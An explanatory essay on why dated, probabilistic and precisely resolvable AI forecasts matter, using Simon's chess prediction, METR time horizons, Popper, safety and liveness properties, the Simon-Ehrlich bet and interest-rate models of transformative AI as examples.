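# Time horizons in AI forecasts: why the date matters as much as the event

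## What must a prediction contain before anyone can check it?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, what that will change, and when. A forecast usually combines a claim about an event with a claim about its date. The forecast horizon is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the date it is about. In hindsight, people can easily check whether the event happened and overlook an error in the date. An early prediction about chess shows how much the judgment of a forecast can depend on whether the date is counted.

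On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, gave a speech to the Operations Research Society of America. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and the blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints its most famous passage. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

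The ten years ended in November 1967, and no such chess machine was close to being built. According to the company history in IBM's *Deep Blue*, programs won several amateur tournaments in the 1970s, but none came near the skill of a grandmaster. In May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the speech, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5.

Whether Simon and Newell were right depends on whether the date was part of their claim. If they claimed only that a computer would one day beat the best human player, they were right, and the claim was not trivial. As late as 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether it would ever happen. After the match, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had expected Kasparov to win easily, wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov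 Vs. Deep Blue* (1997, with Simon and Munakata) that the human's defeat was inevitable whether it came in 1997 or 2007. On that view the date hardly matters. But if Simon and Newell claimed that a computer would be champion by November 1967, they were wrong by almost thirty years.

Simon never fully conceded the point. In an interview with Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, he admitted that he had been "off by a factor of four" on chess and explained that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. He now said it would take 40 years instead of 10. This was a new forecast, made three years before the match, and it pointed to 1997. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The chess programmer Hans Berliner recalled laughing at the forecast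 when he heard it (*Herbert Simon*, Chessprogramming wiki). Simon later told him that science needed such predictions because they galvanized a field toward its goals.

That last defence may well be sound, but it defends the forecast as a challenge to researchers, which is no basis for planning. Allowing for a factor of four doesn't excuse the forecast either, since it turns "within ten years" into "within forty", which is a different forecast. The wording of the speech also counts against Simon, because it shows that he could leave a date out when he wanted to. He put "within ten years" into each of the four predictions, including the chess forecast, which failed. For his broadest claim, that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, he said only "a visible future". Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing early AI predictions for a grant-making foundation, notes that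 this claim had no explicit timeline.

### The four parts

A forecast that other people can check has an event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule. The event must happen by the deadline for the prediction to count as true. The resolution rule sets the criteria, in advance, for deciding whether it did. Simon's chess forecast gave a deadline and specified most of the event, but it had no probability or resolution rule.

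A deadline does not make a forecast checkable if the event is vague. Open Philanthropy's study of old forecasts, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The dates are clear, but "wide access" could mean access for thousands of people, millions or billions. Because networks grew steadily from the late 1960s on, the forecast comes true in a different decade depending on which is meant.

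A forecaster who predicts a clear event but gives no date can answer every objection with "not yet". *Five Takeaways on Predictions*, an article from the business publication Commoncog, contrasts the sentence "social media will fade in importance" with the checkable prediction that Twitter would have 20% fewer monthly users in the last quarter of 2022 than in the last quarter of 2019.

Forecasters leave out the probability more often than anything else, and the omission can do real harm. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs landing had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Open Philanthropy, which retells the story, adds that scoring a forecaster also requires probabilities. When half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the record is good if they claimed 50% confidence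 in each and poor if they claimed 90%.

A prediction needs a rule for resolution, which states what would count as the event. Simon predicted that a computer would *be* chess champion, but he didn't say what would count. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov in a match with no official title at stake. A few months later, people on a mailing list discussed whether Simon's forecast had come true, if late. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, argued that it had not, because IBM had built the machine to beat Kasparov in particular and it would probably have been eliminated in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. The founders of the Fredkin Prize had been more careful. Seventeen years before the match, they promised $100,000 for the first computer to *beat* a world champion, and three of Deep Blue's creators collected it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM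 Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

The music prediction is a worse case. Simon told Stewart that it had come true on time, because he had played unidentified recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians and they had found the pieces aesthetically interesting. But in his 1957 speech he had predicted that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in such music, so he had chosen the judges himself and used a much weaker standard. By the test he used in 1994, the prediction was already close to true when he made it, since he mentioned in the same speech that a "competent judge" found the music of a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting.

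In August 1968, nine months after Simon's deadline had passed, the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. As Levy tells it in Levy and Newborn (1982), *The Levy Bet*, he offered to bet £500 against it, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. By contrast with Simon's prediction, this bet named an opponent and a date, and a game of chess has a clear result. In 1978 Levy beat the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto and won the wager, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* confirms. No one had stated a probability, but at even odds the bet made financial sense for McCarthy only if he put his chances above 50%.

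### Rewriting a vague claim

The prediction "AI will soon do the work of a software engineer" can never be proved wrong. A checkable version needs something that somebody measures, such as the time horizon that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes for leading systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on each task around eight times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

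With that in hand the claim might become:

> There is a 60% probability that by 31 December 2027 a company will have released to the public an AI model with a 50% METR time horizon of at least 160 hours. METR's first published estimate for the model will settle the prediction. If METR has published no estimate by 30 June 2028, or considers its tasks too short to measure a time horizon that long, three software engineers named today will decide by majority vote.

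The numbers are only for illustration (160 hours is four working weeks), but every clause is there to prevent a later dispute about whether the forecast came true. The deadline applies to the model's release, so a slow evaluation can't turn a true forecast into a false one. The success rate is needed because METR also reports 80% time horizons, which are lower for the same model. The fallback is needed because the measure could become unusable before the deadline. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks then in use. Ordinary statistics can fail in the same way. Open Philanthropy describes a forecast from 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Although the forecast gave a number and a date, the researchers who tried to check it found two sources, neither with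 a figure for exactly that year, and had to guess.

Naming judges in advance is a reasonable way to settle a forecast when no measurement exists. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Because that phrase is vague, the question also named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the physics, and judges may die or lose interest. Open Philanthropy thinks this method would make almost any vague forecast precise, but would often be too expensive.

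Making the forecast precise loses some of its original meaning. An engineer's job is more than a series of separate tasks, and most engineers who succeeded only half the time would be fired, so a reader could consistently accept the new forecast and reject the old one. Open Philanthropy admits that it leaves most of its internal forecasts imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible, or far too much work, to state precisely. This is a serious objection to precision for its own sake, especially for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, because experts disagree about what would count. Forecasters usually get around this by making several narrow forecasts about one broad claim. They might then learn, for example, that the time horizon had reached 160 hours while companies went on hiring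 engineers as before, a useful result that the vague forecast would have hidden.

### Probabilities with dates attached

The 60% in the rewritten forecast is a by-date probability, the chance that an event happens on or before a given date. The same forecaster will have probabilities for other dates, perhaps 20% for the end of March 2027 and 85% for the end of 2029. Plotted over all dates, these probabilities form the forecaster's curve. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by March 2027 has also happened by 2029. It doesn't have to reach 100%. If it levels off at 95%, the forecaster sees a 5% chance that the event never happens.

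The median date is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. For this forecaster it might be October 2027. Newspapers tend to misreport a median date as "expert predicts X in October 2027", when the forecaster sees an even chance that X will not have happened by the end of that month. A forecaster whose curve levels off at 40% has no median date.

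Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years but gave no probability. If he had said 30%, the failure in 1967 would not have been embarrassing. The Brier score grades a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967 would have scored 0.9 squared, or 0.81. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Scoring a forecast that gives a probability for each of many dates requires an extension of the Brier score.

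Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. A single forecast can't show calibration, and even a long record can make a forecaster look better than they are. Open Philanthropy points out that anyone can look perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. It has a similar worry about Brier scores, which are better in data-rich fields like sports and weather than for rare disasters, whoever is forecasting. To interpret a score, readers need to know how hard the questions were.

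### Forecast horizon and task length

A forecast is usually called short-range if its horizon is under a year, medium-range if it is one to ten years, and long-range if it is longer. These boundaries are conventions. Open Philanthropy starts the long range at ten years, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock mostly used "long-term" to mean three to five years. His studies of expert prediction supply much of the evidence on accuracy. Simon's chess forecast, at exactly ten years, is on the border between medium-range and long-range.

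A forecast horizon is different from a METR time horizon, despite the shared word. A forecast horizon is the calendar time between a forecast and the date it names, while a METR time horizon is a size of task. One of the measure's main creators explains in a METR (2026) piece on common misreadings that it represents the human labor a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter than a person would need. The rewritten forecast above involves both kinds of horizon. Made at the start of December 2026, it has a forecast horizon of thirteen months and concerns a METR time horizon of 160 hours. By the end of June 2027, its forecast horizon will have shrunk to six months, but the METR time horizon it concerns will still be 160 hours.

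## Why does "it will happen eventually" say so little?

Without its deadline, the forecast about METR time horizons would be that a company will eventually release an AI model with a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours. The forecaster could still answer "not yet" at the end of 2027, 2050 or 2100, so the forecast could never be proven false.

The philosopher Karl Popper explained why in the 1930s. He called "There are white ravens" a strictly existential statement, because it has no limits of place or time. One white raven would prove it, but no failed search can disprove it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns. "It will happen eventually" is an existential statement about dates. It means that the event will happen on some future day, and waiting can't disprove that, because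 there are always more days to come.

"AI will never do X" is a universal statement, like "all swans are white". A single counterexample would refute it, but no amount of waiting could confirm it. Popper thought the laws of nature had this form. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, and one working machine would overturn it. "Never" usually sounds more reckless than "eventually", but Popper wanted scientists to risk being wrong. By his standard, "AI will never do X" is a better scientific claim than "AI will eventually do X", which no observation can refute.

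### Slow or broken?

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to prove that programs work. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished "safety" properties, which require that something bad never happens, from "liveness" properties, which require that something good eventually happens. ("Safety" here is much narrower than in "AI safety".) Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. Green lights in both directions at a crossing violate safety, and anyone there can see it. A light that never turns green violates liveness, but a driver waiting at it can't tell whether it is broken or just slow.

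*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Any run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. With a liveness property, every finite history α has some infinite continuation β such that α followed by β has the property. So however long the good thing has failed to happen, it still can.

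The two kinds of property therefore need different evidence. Tripakis (2019) notes in his lecture slides, *Formal Specification*, that a record of a safety violation is finite, while a record of a liveness violation is infinite. *Safety versus Liveness*, a lesson on Lamport's website, gives the example of a program that is supposed to stop. To be sure that it doesn't, one would have to look at its entire behavior. Similarly, people who doubt an undated forecast can never be sure it is wrong, because they only ever have the history so far.

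A deadline makes a forecast refutable. The software newsletter Computer Things lists requirements that something happen within a certain time among the safety properties. If a forecast says "by 31 December 2027" and the event hasn't happened by midnight on that day, the failure is visible and permanent. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A common type of AI forecast, "not this decade, but eventually", combines the two. "Not this decade" is the safety part, and a breakthrough next year would refute it. "Eventually" is the liveness part, and no delay, however long, can refute it.

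Drivers who have waited several minutes at a red light decide it is broken, because they know roughly how long a red light lasts. People who listen to forecasts also supply their own deadlines. In a passage from their book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib (2015), Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame absurd, but explain that forecasters make many of them, mostly in good faith. The forecasters and their audience have a rough timeline in mind, so the forecast makes sense when it is made and nobody thinks to state the date. Years later, people's memories of that timeline have faded.

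Even a stated deadline can be pushed back when it passes. Louis Menand, who reviewed an earlier book of Tetlock's for The New Yorker, gives an example from gossip in a passage that Commoncog reprints. Someone predicts that a woman will leave her boyfriend within a month. If the couple are still together a month later, "the deadline can be extended without penalty", and the predictor says it's only a matter of time. If they marry and are unhappy, the prediction was at least wrong in the right direction. Nobody objects, because the prediction was really a way of saying that the boyfriend isn't good enough for her. Some undated forecasts about AI are probably similar, and show more about how impressed the speaker is than about the future.

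Professional forecasters extend deadlines too. In the review excerpted in *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005), Menand writes that experts who turn out to be wrong rarely admit it, and that one of their standard excuses is that they were "just off on timing". Sometimes the excuse is true, as it was for Simon and chess, but that doesn't help anyone who made plans around the date. Well-known pundits also have little reason to accept stricter rules. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that a famous pundit who enters a forecasting tournament against ordinary people is expected to win, so the pundit can at best meet expectations and has a good chance of doing worse.

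Leaving out the date also makes a correct forecast less impressive. A writer for the Cato Institute predicted trouble at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, and a senior Fannie Mae official publicly criticized him for it. Both companies collapsed in 2008. The writer had thought his forecast was impressive, and very few people had made it in public. After reading Tetlock and Gardner he was less sure, because he had never given a date.

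### Two forecasters who agree on "eventually"

His doubt was reasonable, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose Anna and Ben both say that AI will eventually do a certain task. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of it happening in any given year, if it hasn't already. Ben thinks the chance is 1%. This yearly chance is called the hazard, and for simplicity both assume it stays the same.

If the hazard is *h*, the chance that the event has not happened after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For any hazard above zero, this shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the chance that the event happens at some point is 1. Anna and Ben are therefore both certain that it will happen eventually, even though Anna's median date is a little over three years away and Ben's is 69 years away.

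| Deadline | Anna's by-date probability (20% a year) | Ben's by-date probability (1% a year) | Odds for Anna over Ben if the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 |
| 5 years | 67% | 5% | 14 to 1 |
| 10 years | 89% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 50 years | almost 100% | 39% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 100 years | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| No deadline | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

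The last column is for a reader who began with equal trust in Anna and Ben. Anna gave the event a 67% chance of happening within five years and Ben gave it 5%, so if it happens in that time, the reader should favor Anna's view by about 14 to 1. If it doesn't, the reader should favor Ben's by about 3 to 1, because he gave that outcome a 95% chance and she gave it 33%. As the deadline moves further away, the reader learns less about who was right if the event happens in time, and with no deadline the reader learns nothing about that from the event happening.

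Popper gives an extreme example in an appendix to *Conjectures and Refutations* (reproduced in a forum thread, Pelle's *Karl Popper*, 2019). It is the theory that some sequence of Latin couplets, recited in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. Popper thought this was false, but no observation could refute it. In a large enough universe, a statement of this kind is "almost logically true", because there are so many chances for it to hold somewhere. He concluded that no evidence could even lower its probability. An undated forecast allows unlimited time, much as Popper's theory allows unlimited space. When a forecaster is certain that something will happen eventually, most of that certainty may come from the lack of a deadline.

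The result depends on the hazard not falling toward zero too quickly, and a constant hazard is a strong assumption. Suppose Anna's hazard starts at 20% and then halves every year, perhaps because researchers lose interest or run out of money. Her curve then rises for a few years and levels off at about 35%, which is the chance that the event ever happens. So someone who confidently says "eventually" is at least denying that the hazard will fall this quickly, which is a real but weak claim about the world.

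### How a vague event hides the date

The 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" had dates but was still hard to check. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the experiment that produced it, in which 82 people took part at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Gordon and Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels of experts and, between rounds, told each panel how its members had answered. For each possible breakthrough, the experts on the science panel divided their probability among several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening.

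The forecast gives the dates 1971 and 1991, but 1991 is almost certainly not a deadline. Open Philanthropy lists another forecast from the same study, that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Gordon and Helmer's text gives those two years as the quartiles of the experts' answers. If the data store's dates are also quartiles, a quarter of the panel thought the chance of having it would reach 50% only after 1991.

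The forecast's wording is also vague. Computer networks had thousands of users in the 1970s, millions by the early 1990s and about a billion by 2005, so depending on the meaning of "wide access" the forecast came true early in the range, around the end of it or about fourteen years late. On a strict reading, the internet isn't a *central* facility at all, and the event may still not have happened. When an event is this vague, anyone defending the forecast can wait to see what happens and then choose a meaning, which moves the date without openly changing it.

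Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for specific dates for developments that were bound to be gradual. They thought some of this was unavoidable, because precise questions need legalistic wording, which many of the experts would have hated.

Gordon and Helmer did try to fix one question, about intelligent machines. They first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the middle half of the answers stretched to "never". They then changed the event to a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions in English, and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. Some of the narrowing may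 have come from the experts seeing one another's answers, and Gordon and Helmer admit that rewording questions did not generally produce more agreement. The reworded question also describes a different and much easier event. Still, at least some of the experts' disagreement about the date was probably disagreement about what the question meant.

### When "eventually" does exclude something

The first answers to that question also show when an undated claim can be worth making. Some of the experts apparently thought that the event would never happen, and "it will happen eventually" directly contradicts that view.

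Suppose that Carol joins Anna and Ben, and thinks no machine will ever be able to do the task. Her hazard is zero in every year. If the event happens on any date, Carol is wrong and both of the others may be right. Learning that the event will happen eventually can also change the probabilities for particular dates. Suppose a reader gives Carol's view a 40% chance of being right and the event a 30% chance of happening within five years. If this reader learned that the event will happen one day, the 40% would disappear and the 30% would become 30 out of 60, or 50%. The probability of the event happening by any other date would rise in the same proportion. A reader who had already ruled out Carol's view would learn nothing.

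An undated claim tells people more when more of them doubt that the thing is possible. In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human at chess, so "it will happen eventually" was worth saying. The same claim would have told people very little by the evening before Deep Blue's last game against Kasparov.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that unfalsifiable claims could play an important part in science and that some of them became testable later. His example was Copernicus's theory that the earth goes around the sun, which made no refutable predictions until later astronomers found ways to test it. But he also thought that merely claiming something exists contributed little. Chemists had looked in vain for element 72 until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory, which helped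 them find it. Similarly, an AI forecaster who says what has to come before an event gives other people something to check along the way.

A "never" claim can teach people something in the same way, if it comes with a reason. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, and later chess programs removed any doubt. Hofstadter's claim had no date, but people could still see that it was wrong and learn that a machine can play chess better than anyone without being generally intelligent. This is the best case for undated claims, because the dispute was about what kind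 of machine could do something, and a single machine was enough to settle it.

Even so, nobody could have used Hofstadter's speculation, or its opposite, to work out when the machine would come. Simon's deadline had already passed in 1967 without a machine champion, but that was only weak evidence for "never", because at that point a world in which the machine was thirty years away looked much the same as one in which it would never come.

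Many "never" claims are also too vague to be clearly refuted. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get any significant market share. Before we could call this prediction wrong, as it clearly seems to be, we would have to answer the questions listed in a reader's notes on *Superforecasting*: what share is significant, of which market, and how small a chance counts as none? People who say that AI will never be "truly" creative, or never "really" understand anything, can likewise avoid being proved wrong by changing their definitions, much as people who say "eventually" can keep postponing the date.

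A list of things that people said computers would never do, and that computers now do, is a fair warning against confident claims of impossibility, but it can't show how often those claims are wrong. An undated "never" claim can be refuted but not confirmed, so the only ones that get settled are the failures. The bias runs the other way for "eventually" claims, which are settled only when they come true. On undated claims alone, AI's optimists would have a perfect record and its skeptics would never have been right, whichever group had the better judgment. A skeptic like Carol can be proved right only if she gives a date. If she says that no machine will do the task before 2040, and none has by 1 January 2040, her claim is confirmed.

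## What does an error of timing cost?

Preparation takes time and rarely lasts forever, so a forecast that is right about an event but wrong about its date can be useless to someone who must prepare for it. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on a program to protect against some event. The program takes five years to build, and its equipment wears out at year fifteen. The program averts a $10 billion loss if the event comes between those dates and does nothing otherwise.

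Two advisers, David and Emma, are both certain that the event will come eventually, but David gives it a 15% chance of coming between year five and year fifteen, and Emma gives it 60%. The program costs $2 billion and breaks even at a probability of 20%. It is worth 15% of $10 billion, or $1.5 billion, by David's estimate and $6 billion by Emma's. David should therefore advise against building it and Emma should advise building it, even though they agree that the event will happen.

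A median date isn't enough to decide whether the program is worth buying. David might think there is a 45% chance of the event by year five and a 60% chance by year fifteen. His median date then falls inside the period when the program works, but the program is still a bad buy. The government needs the difference between the two probabilities, which is the 15% chance that the event happens in that period. It also needs to know where he puts the other 85%. It can wait and build later if most of that lies after year fifteen, but it needs something quicker if most lies before year five.

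Anna and Ben, who put the yearly chance of an event at 20% and 1%, would disagree about this program too. Anna would build it because her estimate implies a 29% chance of the event in the ten years that matter, while Ben wouldn't because his implies 9%. Someone who put the yearly chance at 50% wouldn't build it either, because the event would almost certainly come before the program was ready.

The cost of a mistake also depends little on how many years off the forecast was. If the government builds the program expecting the event in year six and the event comes in year fourteen, the error costs nothing, even though the forecast was eight years off. If the event comes in year four, the forecast was only two years off, but the country suffers the full loss and has wasted most or all of the $2 billion.

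### A bet that turned on the decade

In a bet, the choice of dates can decide who pays. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that resources were becoming scarcer, and the economist Julian Simon disagreed. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022), Simon answered that growing scarcity would raise prices. He invited Ehrlich to choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the price would fall.

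Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. He and his colleagues bought $200 worth of each metal on paper. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

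Many people have since treated the result as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested that interpretation by repeating the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, with the same five metals and an equal sum spent on each. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of 84 bets. The decade the two men bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and the best for his side was 1998 to 2008.

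Earlier re-runs of the bet had favored Simon. According to Kiel and colleagues, McClintick and Emmett found in 2005 that he would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Perry found in 2008 that he would have won again between 1990 and 2000. Those studies used only some of the possible periods and left out the rise in commodity prices after 2000.

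The 61.6% figure is less impressive than it looks because the 99 periods overlap. A bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951, and the data contain only ten non-overlapping decades. Simon clearly had a lucky decade, but the evidence that Ehrlich would *usually* have won is fairly weak. A longer run of bets would not have settled the argument about scarcity either, because recessions, cartels, political upheaval and speculation also move metal prices.

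The bet specified the metals, the date and the payment rule precisely, but a ten-year deadline was poorly suited to a claim about the long-run depletion of the earth. The asset manager Jeremy Grantham pointed out in 2011 that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until then, but Ehrlich had paid him 21 years earlier. The journal article *Better lucky than good* treats the wager as if Simon had sold Ehrlich's metals short. A short seller sells a borrowed asset and hopes to buy it back for less, so the dates of the sale and the repurchase matter as much as the asset.

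### What interest rates might reveal about AI dates

Bond investors make dated bets on a much larger scale. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these bets reflect a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes human life as much as the industrial revolution did. In their calculations, they assume that it either raises economic growth to 30% a year or kills everyone.

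In both cases people who saw it coming would save less. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to put money aside now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. The simplest version of the theory is

r = ρ + σg

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including their chance of dying), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

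Investors are not certain about any of this, so in the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used probabilities in a fuller version of the model. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI, if it came, would cause extinction. The table gives the predicted increase in the 30-year real interest rate, compared with a world in which nobody expects transformative AI.

| What investors expected at the end of 2022 | Predicted increase in the 30-year real rate |
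|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The date of transformative AI matters far more here than its outcome. In the 45% case, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 100% lifts the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and none of the real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had ever passed 5%. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years.

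A belief that something will happen eventually, with no date attached, would not affect these numbers. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the interviewer asks whether the eventual death of the universe should make interest rates enormous. Halperin answers that it should, but only on a loan that comes due that far in the future. A 30-year rate reflects what lenders expect over the next 30 years.

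Anyone who thinks bond prices reflect the wrong date can short sell long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Chow and colleagues use the example of a fund whose price would fall by about 60% if rates rose by three points. By the same arithmetic, a one-point fall in rates would cost the short seller about 20%. They warn that rates may move the wrong way first and force an investor to give up the position before prices adjust. If AI killed everyone overnight, prices would never adjust. Someone who borrows money to spend now benefits even if rates never move, but still has to repay the loan if they are wrong about the date.

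### Objections to the argument, and the rates of 2026

The theory depends on people having less use for an extra dollar once AI has made them rich. The economist Nicholas Decker, whose objection appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), doubts that they would. Growth also brings better and entirely new products, and if a dollar will buy much better things in future, people may want to save more. The 2023 paper accepts that new goods could have this effect, and that faster expected growth could lower rates if it came with enough uncertainty, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome.

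Interest rates also depend on who gets the money. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models with opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households' shares of the labor done by AI would depend on their wealth when it was invented, and finds that interest rates would rise substantially beforehand. The second model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), accounts for differences between households in another way. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, and the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero.

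Newer evidence from bond markets counts against the original argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major AI models. Long-term bond yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner, whereas the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

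Andrews and Farboodi think investors take transformative AI seriously, but can't tell what investors expect from it. On the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' forecasts of consumption growth or reduced the probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Another possibility is that the gains from AI will go to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe places to put their money, in which case yields could fall while expected growth rose.

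Rates have also risen a good deal since 2022. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put it at about 2.95% on 24 September. The ten-year real rate reached 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year rates between late February and late September was in real rates, so inflation fears don't seem to be the main reason for this year's increase.

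If AI caused the whole increase of about 1.35 points in the 30-year rate since the end of 2022, that increase would fit a belief that transformative AI has somewhat more than a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found no sign that AI was the cause. They studied the natural rate of interest, roughly the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Their estimates rose by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around 26 AI releases. The study ends in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the increase in 2026, and investors also learn about AI on days when no company releases a model.

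Interest rates are therefore a poor guide to when investors expect an AI boom, because economists disagree about whether the prospect of one would raise or lower rates. Rates are better evidence of whether investors expect extinction. If investors thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, long-term real rates should be far above 3%, because neither better products nor unequal wealth gives people a reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Investors could be wrong about the risk.

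### When the date matters less

For some decisions, people can disagree about the date by decades and still agree on what to do. Suppose a second program takes fifteen years to build, but never lapses and still helps if it is finished late. Each year it is late costs the country $9 billion, while each year it is ready before the event costs $1 billion in upkeep.

Let *p* be the chance that the event comes within the fifteen years needed to build the program. If it does, delaying the start by a year costs about $9 billion, because the program will be late by one more year. If the event comes afterwards, the delay saves $1 billion of upkeep. Starting now is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. More generally, if each year late costs *L* and each year early costs *E*, the government should start now when *p* is greater than *E* / (*E* + *L*).

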